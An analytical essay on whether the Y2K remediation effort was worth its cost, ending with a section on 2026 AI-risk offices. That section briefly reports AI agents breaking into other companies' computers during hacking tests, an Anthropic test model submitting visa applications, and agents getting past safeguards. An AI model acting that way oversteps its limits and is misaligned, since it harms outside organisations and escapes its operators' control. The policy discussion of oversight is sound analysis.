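Koskinen said in January 2000 that if people had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". He thought the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed, and payroll systems would have failed. He also thought telephone service and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. He cited an estimate that about 60 percent of Los Angeles County's computer systems would have stopped, leaving the county unable to pay benefits or its own staff.

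The Los Angeles estimate is useful because staff had gone through thousands of systems to make it. The stock exchange is a weaker example. Thomas quotes a British parliamentary briefing from December 1996 that says the exchange had already completed its Y2K project, after seven years and $30 million. Koskinen may have meant that it could not trade without banks, brokers and telephone companies, many of which still had repairs to make in 1998.

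Hardly anyone proposed doing nothing, though. Quiggin wanted organisations to repair the few systems that had to run without interruption, such as an aeroplane's navigation system. For the rest, he recommended "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only after they broke. The useful comparison is between what organisations did and this cheaper plan. Koskinen's prediction does not settle that comparison, because engineers would still have repaired the most urgent systems under Quiggin's plan.

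They disagreed mainly about large systems that run at intervals, such as payroll, benefits and billing. Waiting for these to fail before fixing them works well if the failures are obvious and few happen at once. Suppose a department's programmers can repair two systems a week. They can keep up if ten fail over a year, but if 100 fail in the first week of January, the last will not work again until December. Los Angeles County expected failures on that scale, so waiting was a poor plan there even for systems that could safely be down for a few days.

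Waiting to repair a system until it fails also does not work if nobody notices the failure. From January 2000, PathLAN, a computer system used by nine British hospitals, miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome, and some who should have had further tests were told they did not need them. Staff recognised the problem only after a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies born with the condition, which was too late for a repair to help those families.

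PathLAN shows that a wrong date can do lasting damage without stopping a computer. It failed despite Britain's large Y2K programme, so it is not an example of harm the programme prevented. Quiggin has pointed out that ordinary software makes mistakes all the time and that organisations usually correct them afterwards. That is a good reason not to fix every date fault in a billing system in advance, but a much weaker reason to leave medical software alone.

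### Italy and other late starters

The best evidence for Quiggin's view comes from countries that prepared less. Italy's national Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Months before the date change, its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the problem was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Some Italian courthouse computers then got prisoners' dates wrong by a century, but Italy had no major breakdown.

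The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that the mild results abroad were "somewhat surprising". It and others have offered several explanations, most of them with little data:

| Why late starters may have done well | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| They depended less on computers | Countries with fewer telephone lines per person generally spent less per line | A direct measure of how much they relied on computers |
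| They used repairs and tools that others had developed | The cost of repairing a line of code fell from dollars to cents | How many countries used the tools, and for what |
| Multinational companies helped them | The Senate committee's judgment | The companies' spending in each country |
| They did a lot of work in late 1999 | The Senate committee's judgment | When each country made its repairs |
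| They set clocks back | The Senate committee's statement that this was common | A count of the systems involved |
| Staff stood by or ran services by hand | Some reports of this from companies and utilities | How many failures this prevented |

Only the explanations about computer dependence and cheaper repairs are backed by figures. According to Thomas, the International Y2K Cooperation Center used telephone lines as a rough guide to how many computers a country had, and compared them with estimates of Y2K spending in 1999. The United States had spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38.

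These figures make it hard to accept Quiggin's statement that the countries of Europe had done "little or nothing". Italy spent half as much per telephone line as the United States did that year. But the United States had been spending since 1995, and if International Data Corporation was right that it spent $134 billion in total, that was about $780 a line. Italy's total per line was therefore somewhere between half and an eighth of the American one, with the lower figure assuming that Italy spent almost nothing before 1999.

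Lower dependence on computers can explain only part of this gap. Italy had roughly three-quarters as many telephone lines per person as the United States. Koskinen's point that many power and telephone systems abroad had no digital controls is more convincing for poor countries. Quiggin also argued that, among countries that used computers widely, those relying on old mainframes and programs from the 1970s and 1980s should have had the most trouble.

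The fall in repair costs is a better explanation for Italy. By mid-1999, American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency had published a brochure listing which systems in a chemical plant were at risk and how to fix them. An Italian plant could start with that list, whereas American engineers had needed to test everything. The Conversation similarly argues that software suppliers issued corrections worldwide and so protected customers who had done nothing themselves, but it gives no figures for how many benefited.

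Quiggin answered that if borrowing repairs worked so well, Australia should have done it too. This is a fair criticism of Australia, but it applies less to the United States. If every country had waited for someone else to do the first tests and write the tools, there would have been nothing to borrow. Countries with large, complicated systems also had less time to spare. Koskinen said federal agencies had needed four years and were still working in mid-1999.

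Setting clocks back is harder to interpret. The Senate committee says in one place that "many" countries and organisations did it, and in another that it accounted for "most" foreign fixes. If the higher estimate is right, much of the world got past the date cheaply and put off a permanent repair. This would support Quiggin's claim that a cheaper approach was possible, but it would also mean that these countries took precautions rather than simply waiting for failures.

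Transportation Secretary Rodney Slater said that American airlines made up half of the world's aviation, so their repairs also protected services abroad, Nextgov reported.

### Small firms at home

Small American businesses are in some ways a better comparison than Italy, because they used the same software, power and telephones as the companies that had prepared. They numbered more than 23 million, and surveys had found that many were not ready. The Council later acknowledged that there were relatively few reports of failures among them, but suggested that small firms had little reason to report a problem they could fix quickly.

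Quiggin replied that the Council had just described a successful policy of fix on failure. Koskinen came close to agreeing. When asked whether people could have made smaller repairs as needed, he said many had done so at the end and seemed to have "gotten through it well". He insisted only that organisations with large computer systems could not have done the same.

The two men therefore agreed on small firms and on the most critical systems. They still disagreed about how much large organisations should have spent on everything else, and the published totals do not separate that spending from the rest. The experience of small firms does not settle the dispute either, because a bank with millions of lines of code may not know where to look for the dates that a shop with one computer can correct by hand.

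### Forecasts that went wrong

Yardeni's forecast of a global recession was the best known of the economic warnings. In July 1997 he put the chance of a recession as bad as the one in 1973–74 at 30 percent. He raised it to 40 percent that November and to 60 percent in March 1998, after reading OMB's reports on the agencies' slow progress. No such recession followed the date change.

The absence of a recession doesn't prove Yardeni's odds were wrong, since a 60 percent chance of recession leaves a 40 percent chance of avoiding one. The agencies also sped up after he wrote, and he had said he would lower the figure if things improved. But he also made the stronger claim that the Y2K problem would be a "non-event only if the global network is fixed 100%", and that was false. The problems with Medicare claims and duplicate card charges in January 2000 came from systems that nobody had fully fixed,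 and the economy carried on.

His mistake was to assume that one failure would spread through many connected systems. Thomas, who defends the repair effort, concedes that organisations depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. When one supplier or system failed, people could often get the work done another way. He also accepts that consultants, suppliers, journalists and religious groups had exaggerated the threat, and that some had done so to get owners to act.

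Quiggin's own forecast was much better. In his September 1999 article "Y2K bug may never bite", he started from Gartner's estimate that 35 percent of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so he thought the best estimate for 2000 was also none, even without further repairs.

This argument was reasonable but too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been one, there would still have been about a 37 percent chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been about two. The first systems to process dates in 2000 were also those that looked ahead, such as accounting and renewal systems. Equipment that read only the current date could not fail until midnight on 31 December 1999, when Gartner expected a jump in embedded-system failures. Many organisations had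 also finished their repairs by 1999, so the year was quiet partly because of the spending that Quiggin criticised.

### What people knew when they spent the money

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in February 2000 that the spending had been necessary. It said that testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of doing less were too great. The committee was not neutral, since it had spent two years urging people to make repairs. But it was right to judge the decision by what people knew then rather than by the outcome.

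In 1998 nobody could estimate the odds of a disaster from experience. Robert Shapiro, the Commerce Department official who directed Brown and Campbell's study, wrote in its foreword that there were no close historical parallels and no data from similar events. He saw only small similarities with natural disasters, partly because system owners had known about the date for years and could prepare for it. Nobody yet knew how low the failure rate for embedded chips was.

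Quiggin thought that the case for a cheaper approach was available early in 1999 and "clearly decisive by mid-1999". But organisations spent only about a quarter of the $114 billion total in 1999, and perhaps an eighth in the second half of that year. Even if he was right about what people should have known, a change of policy in mid-1999 could have saved only a small part of the total. He would need different evidence to show that the spending of 1997 and 1998 was unreasonable at the time.

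He had good reasons to doubt predictions of collapse. Leap years had caused date errors for decades without much publicity, and competent designers avoided relying on dates where a mistake would be dangerous. But nobody could tell from this which systems competent people had designed.

Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, saw the effort as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they are certain how large it is. They were surprised that companies and governments had supported the effort, since both routinely opposed precautionary policies on the environment. They also observed that people rarely discussed whether the cost was justified, and usually said it was worth paying "just to be on the safe side".

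That answer doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on safety. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticises the wider habit of planning for what might happen without asking how likely it is, and uses the Y2K problem as one example. In this case, uncertainty justified testing and repairing the systems that could do the most damage, but it was a poor reason to give equipment such as fax machines the same attention.

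### Why some organisations did too much

Quiggin attributed the excess to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who argued for waiting might save money but would be in trouble if anything broke, while one who recommended checking everything took almost no risk, because people could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. The risk of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, since a jury would have little sympathy for a company that had known about the fault and ignored it.

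Koskinen described the same pressure in his interview with the Office of International Information Programs. After a major failure, he said, nobody would accept an executive saying, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right". At a U.S. Senate hearing on Y2K spending, one speaker recalled that some people had compared questioning the cost to questioning a firefighter's use of water. An Air Force official told researchers for a National Academies study that every Y2K effort had aimed to lower risk, and that this "drove all the decisions we made".

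Brown and Campbell predicted from economic theory that an organisation's spending would depend on its market. A company with many competitors could not easily raise its prices, so it would accept some risk of failure. A company with few competitors would copy what they did. Regulated companies and government agencies could pass the cost on, so they would try to find every fault. This suggests that the organisations with the most important systems were also the most likely to overspend.

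Some of the preparation was wasteful. Thomas says some suppliers made customers buy unnecessary upgrades, in some cases by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. In a blog post 25 years after the date change, Quiggin recalled sitting on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports. It had no systems that depended critically on dates, but the recommended checks even included its microwave ovens.

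Koskinen answered such criticism by saying that the largest companies were not naive and had made their own decisions. He said that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew of thought it could have done as well with half the money. Those companies had good reason to defend what they had spent, but they also knew their own systems. Even if they were all right that half would not have been enough, they could still have wasted a tenth or a fifth of their budgets.

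Quiggin attributed the panic to reliance on lawsuits, arguing that it was confined to English-speaking countries, where people rely more on them to settle blame. But the Senate committee reported that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. If so, fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole reason for high spending. Heavy use of computers may explain more of it.

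### When would $100 billion have been worth it?

A simple calculation gives the size of loss that would have justified the total. Suppose the $100 billion removed 90 percent of the harm that people could otherwise expect. The benefit is 0.9 times the expected loss, so the spending breaks even when

0.9 × expected loss = $100 billion.

The expected loss must therefore be more than about $111 billion. An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its chance of happening, so a guaranteed loss of $111 billion counts the same as a 37 percent chance of losing $300 billion.

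Yardeni estimated that a slump like the one in 1973–74 would cost the United States $300 billion in lost output. At the 30 percent odds he gave in July 1997, the expected loss was $90 billion, too little to justify the spending. At 40 percent it was $120 billion, and at 60 percent it was $180 billion, and either would justify the spending. The odds he gave in less than a year therefore varied enough to change whether the spending was justified.

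The result also depends on how much of the loss the repairs removed:

| Share of the loss removed | Expected loss needed to break even | Chance of a $300 billion slump needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 billion | 37% |
| 75% | $133 billion | 44% |
| 50% | $200 billion | 67% |
| 25% | $400 billion | Even certainty would not be enough |

Other assumptions would make the spending easier to justify. If a quarter of the money went to purchases that companies would have made later anyway, and buying early added no cost, the real cost was $75 billion. An expected loss of about $83 billion would then be enough to justify it. Yardeni's odds also allowed for repairs already under way, so the loss without any repairs should have been larger. His figure covered lost output but not injuries or mistakes in medical care.

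The calculation treats the $100 billion as a single purchase, so it cannot show whether the last dollar was well spent. Suppose the expected loss was $300 billion. Spending the first $40 billion on repairs to the most dangerous systems removes 80 percent of that loss, or $240 billion. Spending the other $60 billion on less important systems removes another 10 percent, or $30 billion. The whole programme saves $270 billion at a cost of $100 billion, but the last $60 billion saves only half of what it costs, and the country would be better off not spending it.

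These amounts are invented, because nobody recorded how much risk each part of the spending removed. But the example shows how Koskinen could have been right that the effort was worthwhile even if Quiggin was right that much of it was wasteful. It also shows why a list of needless inspections cannot prove that the whole programme was a mistake.

Testing Quiggin's proposal properly would mean weighing the expected extra harm from fixing less important systems only when they failed against the money saved by waiting, minus the cost of emergency repairs. This would require separate figures for critical and less important systems, which the Commerce Department's total does not provide.

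### The preparedness paradox

When prevention succeeds, it removes the visible evidence that it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox. Davison told Slate that people who avoid a problem have no evidence that they succeeded. Koskinen expected something like this on his first day, when he called his job a "bag-holder" position that would bring him little credit for success.

The paradox explains why a quiet New Year cannot prove that the danger was small. It cannot prove that the danger was large either, because people who had spent money on useless checks would have seen the same result as people who had prevented a blackout. Mussington (2002), in *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked whether the expensive effort was justified and found the debate still open. Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event that hardly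 anyone had changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

Better records could have narrowed the disagreement, because organisations could observe part of what would have happened without repairs. They could keep an unrepaired copy of a system on separate equipment, run it past midnight, and record the results. A random sample of such tests would have been much more informative than a list of the most alarming cases. For each fault, engineers needed to record whether anyone would have noticed it, how many people it would have affected, and how long an emergency repair would have taken.

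Accountants could have separated the cost of repairs from the cost of early replacements and of inspections that found nothing. Those figures, for each kind of system, would have shown where further checking stopped being worthwhile. Foreign governments could have recorded which systems they repaired and when, and where they only set the clocks back.

Small firms would have been the easiest group to study. Early in 2000, officials could have chosen several thousand at random, including some that had made no preparations, and asked what had failed and what it had cost to fix. The 1998 disclosure act provided a way to keep the firms' answers confidential.

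## What the Y2K record means for offices set up to prevent AI harm

Britain and the United States have set up government offices to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence (AI). If no disaster happens, people may argue about these offices as they still argue about the Y2K effort, with supporters crediting the offices and critics saying the danger was never large. How much an AI risk office can learn from the Council depends on how alike the two problems are.

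### How the two problems differ

The Y2K problem had a fixed deadline, but AI companies keep releasing new models, and nobody knows which one, if any, will make a disaster possible. The closest thing to a deadline is a model's release. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

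Some accidents happen during testing, however, so a check just before release can come too late to prevent them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. During the testing, the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

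Programmers disagreed about how much damage date faults would do, but they agreed on what a date fault was. AI risk covers several dangers, such as a criminal using a model to help make a weapon or a model doing something its operator never asked for. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a new White House task force asked the president's science advisers in October 2026 for a report on AI risk, listing cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". A measure that reduces one of these dangers may do nothing about the others.

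AI risks also have no standard repair. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of board members to oversee the work. These arrangements may help a company notice and manage a risk, but they do not remove it the way a four-digit year removed the ambiguity about the century.

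Sometimes experts cannot easily say what a repaired model should do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing center and ran it on about 30 leading models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent of the time. Even when a model recognised that someone might misuse an answer, it usually gave one.

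A company could make its models refuse all chemistry questions, but that would also turn away students and drug researchers. People can reasonably disagree about which of these questions a model should answer, whereas nobody working on Y2K disputed that a person born in 1935 would turn 65 in 2000.

Anyone could test for a date fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and publishing the method helped everyone. Scale kept its test questions private because models can learn the answers to widely available tests, which makes their scores meaningless. An AI risk office therefore cannot share its tests as freely as GAO shared its Y2K guide, and its results are harder for others to check.

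Hardly anyone wanted to keep the date fault, but AI companies earn money from some of the abilities that make their models dangerous. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software, for example, could help either the bank or a thief. Longer testing also delays sales, whereas Y2K repairs cost companies money but did not require them to hold back their main product. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that new models needed more time for evaluation, and the heads of two rival companies supported him. Riley (2026) reports in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that Clayton, who leads the White House task force, rejected a coordinated slowdown and warned that "the risk of not being first is high".

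Most of these differences are matters of degree, but AI risk differs in kind because it involves adversaries. A date fault stayed the same after engineers found it, while people who want to misuse a model can look for a way around each new safeguard. Anthropic has disclosed several cases of scientists in foreign countries using its models to research dangerous pathogens, according to N1's Croatian news report *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. An agent can also get around its operator's controls without an outside attacker. A year without incident is weaker evidence of safety than a quiet New Year was in 2000, because attackers and models may behave differently the following year.

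The Council could close once the date had passed and the early failures were under control. Work on AI risk has no such end, since each new model may bring dangers that earlier ones did not.

No single organisation owns all of either problem, which is an important similarity between them. N1 reports that the White House task force will cover finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, several of which were also on the Council's list. Companies that cooperate face similar legal trouble in both cases. The signatories of the AI accord plan to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

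An antitrust exemption would be harder to write for AI companies than it was for Y2K work. AI companies could share warnings about dangerous behaviour under a law like the 1998 disclosure act, but an agreement to release models more slowly comes close to the limits on output that the act did not protect.

### Repairing flaws that AI finds

The closest match to Y2K remediation is the repair of security flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model that was good at finding such flaws, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. In 2026, British officials warned of a "patch wave", a surge of software fixes for organisations to install.

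In this work, an engineer can find the faulty code, change it, and test whether the attack still succeeds. Almost every owner wants the repair. The hard cases are also familiar from Y2K: equipment with embedded chips that are hard to update, old programs that their makers no longer support, and small firms that do not install upgrades, like the merchants that caused duplicate card charges in January 2000.

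An office preparing for a patch wave could start by listing the services people can least do without. OMB produced such a list too late to guide most Y2K repairs. The office could also press organisations to test whole systems, which had not been done before the satellite ground station failed. It could ask for contingency plans too, because some services may have to run without their computers while staff install an urgent patch.

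A surge in software patches can leave a backlog that lasts long after the surge ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's staff can test and install 20 patches a week, and 15 normally arrive. If 60 arrive every week for ten weeks, the backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 400. When arrivals fall back to 15, the staff can clear only five old patches a week, so they need another 80 weeks to catch up. They therefore need to know which patches to install first.

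Attackers make this backlog more dangerous than a backlog of date repairs. A date fault did the same damage whether or not anyone had described it in public. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and they can then exploit that flaw in organisations that have not installed the patch. Each flaw therefore has its own deadline, and nobody knows exactly when it is. Publishing progress also carries a risk that it did not with Y2K. A hospital that announces it is 40 percent finished may reassure its patients, but it also tells attackers that many of its systems are still vulnerable.

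The work will not end on a particular day, because programmers keep introducing new flaws and better models may find old ones that earlier models missed. Organisations may need to keep their inventories and testing staff permanently, whereas many Y2K teams could return to other work in 2000.

The benefit of security patches may be easier to measure than the benefit of Y2K repairs. By January 2000 most large organisations had finished their Y2K work, which left few unrepaired systems for comparison. Attackers often try the same flaw on many organisations, only some of which have installed the patch, so researchers could compare how often the attacks succeed in each group. The result would need care, because organisations that install patches quickly probably have better defences in other ways too. Even so, it would be better evidence of what would have happened without the repairs than the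 lack of serious disruption in January 2000 was for Y2K.

### Three AI risk offices

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart began under President Joe Biden and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Both offices mainly test and study models. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is more like the Council because its job is to coordinate other agencies.

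| | The Council | UK AI Security Institute | US center | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Coordinate preparations for one computer fault | Test advanced models and study their risks | Test models and develop standards and guidance | Coordinate federal AI policy, plan for threats and keep the country in the lead |
| Powers | Could ask agencies for staff and information; could not order companies to act | Cannot order companies to act | Cannot order companies to act | No new powers over companies; can recommend how agencies use theirs |
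| Rank | Full-time chair who reported to the president | Part of the science and technology department | Division of the Commerce Department with an acting head | Led by the director of national intelligence; reports to the president and his chief of staff |
| Access to companies | Through trade associations and regulators | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Meetings with companies and a planned reporting system |
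| Public reporting | Four assessments in 1999 | Publishes research and some test results | Stopped publishing its model safety reports by August 2026 | Report to the president due in February 2027 |

The two testing offices were more than two years old when companies disclosed the incidents of summer 2026. Trump announced the Force afterwards, so the testing offices are closer to the Council in timing. But they did not prevent the incidents, which happened during companies' own tests, and they had no authority to make a company change those tests. They may have helped companies correct other faults, but outsiders would need records of that work to judge its value.

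Clayton's task is broader than Koskinen's, which was to fix a fault that nobody wanted. Trump said the Force would ensure the country "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Riley reports that the charter also requires plans for AI threats, while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", which is when companies bend rules to their own advantage. Clayton therefore has to promote AI while preparing for the harm it might do, and a longer safety test could help with the second aim at the expense of the first.

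The Force has high rank, but its leaders have other jobs. Clayton runs national intelligence, a post the Senate confirmed him for only in July 2026. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Because they have these other duties, the four are more like Katzen before the Council existed than like Koskinen.

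The Force also has little time. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which Gold says started a 120-day period, so its report is due about 12 February 2027. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report would be due about 1 February. According to N1, the Force itself lasts only 120 days unless Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, extends it or moves its work to another agency. The Council had almost two years before the date change to build relationships with agencies and industries, and even then some of its most useful information arrived late.

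### Powers, prosecutors and independence

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, but warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of problems. Stan describes the group's first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

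Under its charter, the Force is to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to report such problems to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Two Democratic members of Congress criticised the plan. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

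The Force is closer to law enforcement than the Council was. Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also leads an agency that can investigate companies. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will organise the department's civil and criminal enforcement and be its main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. These links may persuade companies to take Clayton's requests seriously, but they may also make an engineer less willing to report a mistake, because the report could reach prosecutors.

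An AI reporting system would probably need to protect reports in some way, as the 1998 disclosure act did by keeping certain survey answers confidential. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it.

The American testing center has a different weakness, its small budget. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Koskinen could manage with less because agencies and companies paid for the repairs themselves, but a testing office has to pay for its own experts and computing. The center also lost its new director within days in April 2026. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since.

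Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings that AI companies disliked. Others thought closer contact with Trump could bring the center more attention and money.

In the Y2K effort, Koskinen benefited from reporting to the president, while GAO's auditors could criticise the agencies and the Council because they worked for Congress. This suggests that an AI testing office that answers to the White House may get more cooperation from agencies, but that people would have less reason to trust its findings.

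In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could no longer close the center or change its purpose without going to Congress, though this would not guarantee the center's independence.

The center has stopped publishing its own findings about particular models, and members of Congress began asking why in August. It has still helped Scale produce the DualChem benchmark and worked with two security agencies on ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents get out of control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes those practices. But a company's benchmark and general advice are poor substitutes for the center's own findings about particular models.

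So far, the Force has been less open than the Council. Clinton published the full text of the order that created the Council. Trump announced the Force on social media, and journalists obtained its charter from other sources. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises under the September accord.

### Two lessons people draw from Y2K

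Good evidence supports part of the view that Y2K proves early coordination works and that the public then mocks it. The date fault was real, tests exposed it before 2000, and federal agencies repaired systems that were far behind schedule in 1998. If the Council had waited for a national failure, it would have had no time to organise the repairs. Officials who start early also cannot point to the disaster they prevented, so an AI risk office should not have to cite a catastrophe to justify its budget.

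By this reasoning, the incidents of 2026 are like the date failures that appeared before 2000. The error in the military supply system, for example, did limited damage but showed officials what similar faults could do elsewhere. An agent that breaks out of a test may serve as the same kind of warning.

The Y2K record does not show how much of the success was due to coordination, and late starters such as Italy also avoided major breakdowns. An office that answers every critic by saying that success is invisible can defend useless work the same way, so it needs evidence that would look different if it had achieved nothing.

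Others take the opposite lesson, that a quiet outcome can hide exaggerated warnings. They can point to the early estimates for embedded chips, the recession Yardeni predicted, and the consultants who profited from alarm. Some AI companies could likewise gain from alarming forecasts if these led to rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. An office might exaggerate too, because people would blame it more for missing a disaster than for ordering unnecessary tests.

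This is a good reason to question warnings about AI, but it does not justify ignoring them. Engineers had to test embedded chips to learn that most were harmless, and PathLAN showed the limits of Quiggin's cheaper plan. Fix on failure may be a sensible plan for an AI program that gives shoppers the wrong delivery date, but it would be a bad one for a model that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, because nobody could undo the release.

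Both lessons therefore support spending more on failures that would be irreversible, hard to notice or likely to happen in many places at once, but neither can be used to estimate how probable those failures are. Mistakes in either direction also do more harm over time with AI than they did with Y2K. The Y2K effort was largely over by early 2000, even where it had been wasteful, but an unnecessary AI rule or a danger that officials had wrongly dismissed could remain for decades.

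### Records that would help people judge the result

The proposals below, inferred from gaps in the Y2K evidence, describe what an AI risk office could record while it works. The Council did not test them, and each has a drawback.

#### Forecasts

The Council's forecasts were hard to score because Koskinen expressed confidence in whole industries without estimating the probability of a particular failure or how much repairs had reduced it. An AI risk office could write down such estimates before it acts. For example, it could estimate the chance that attackers will use a certain flaw against more than 100 organisations within six months if most owners install the patch, and the chance if they do not.

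A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. No recession came, so Yardeni's 60 percent chance of one would score 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), while a forecast of 10 percent would have scored 0.01. A single score proves little, but 50 forecasts would start to show whether an office regularly exaggerated.

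Rare disasters are a problem for this method because someone who always puts the chance at zero will have a perfect score until one happens. The office would also need to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as how many new models will fail a particular test. Good forecasts take staff time, and officials may prefer vague questions that cannot embarrass them. Publishing the forecasts could also show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most, so the office could give a sealed copy to auditors, publish a summary, and release the rest after a fixed period.

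#### Faults found and fixed

Nobody kept a national record of how many systems engineers checked, how many Y2K faults they found, or what each fault would have done. Kraft's figures were useful because they covered every controller tested, not only the few that failed. An AI risk office could likewise publish how many models or programs it examined, how many had a serious fault, how long each repair took, and whether a second test confirmed the repair.

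Independent experts could also estimate how much harm a sample of the faults would have caused if they had not been repaired. The experts should record their reasons before they know whether attackers used the same faults elsewhere. The estimates would still depend on judgment, but they would bring the evidence closer to the question Koskinen and Quiggin argued about, which was what would have happened without the repairs.

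These records could help attackers if the office published them too early. The office would have to wait until most owners had installed a fix, and might never be able to describe some biological or military risks in detail. Companies that now share models voluntarily might also stop if they expected bad publicity. Publishing totals without company names would reduce that risk, but then customers couldn't tell which company had the safer model.

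#### Near misses

The ICC's status reports could miss date faults that did no visible damage, and a list of outcomes doesn't show where luck played a part, as it did when the wind-shear alerts failed. For an AI risk office, a near miss might be a case where an agent got past one safeguard before another stopped it. Its report on the near miss should record whether a planned safeguard, an alert employee or luck prevented harm.

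The voluntary practices that the American agencies published already advise companies to report to the government. Michael's planned system could collect the reports in one place. It would need a clear threshold for reporting, since companies test agents constantly and could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. The reports would also need enough detail to compare one year with the next. A rising number of reports could mean that models had become more dangerous, that companies were testing more, or that engineers had become more honest. Recording the number of tests alongside the near misses would help separate these explanations.

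Some reports will have to remain secret. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and AI companies could exchange classified information. Companies might say more this way, and officials could warn them about foreign attackers. But if every report were classified, the public would know less about AI accidents than it knew about Y2K failures. Publishing regular totals and delayed case studies would still give the public some evidence.

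#### Outside audits

Most Y2K readiness figures came from the organisations they described, and OMB did not say how many errors the independent checks had found. Similarly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or hire others to run.

The outside auditors promised in the September accord could help, depending on who chooses and pays them. An auditor that wants to keep a company as a client has a reason to be lenient. Crowell & Moring reports that California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. An office could also choose some of the tests at random, so that neither it nor the companies could show auditors only their best work.

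Auditors should examine the office as well. They could check whether it had dropped difficult models from its list, changed its definition of a serious fault, or left out inconvenient results. GAO could do this in the United States if its staff had the necessary clearances. Audits would be expensive, and few people have the right skills. Anyone with access to an unreleased model or a list of unrepaired flaws might leak it, so auditors might have to work in secure government or company offices and publish only their conclusions.

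#### Review dates

The people collecting Y2K evidence stopped too soon, and no official later collected what they had missed. An AI risk office could avoid this by scheduling and funding later reviews when it begins a project. One review might come after a year, when people still remember their decisions, and another after three years, when slower harms have had time to appear.

The office should also state in advance what results would lead it to expand, shrink or close a project. For instance, if a test found no serious faults in 500 models, reviewers could consider running it less often. They would first have to check that the test could detect a planted fault, because it may be missing real ones.

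The Force's 120-day charter already gives it a review date of a kind. But Wiles, one of the two people the Force reports to, decides whether to extend the charter, and four months is too short to tell whether any of the Force's recommendations worked. A later review by Congress's auditors would give better evidence. Frequent reviews, however, may deter skilled staff from joining an office that could soon close, and a calm period just before a review could lead Congress to close the office while the danger was growing.
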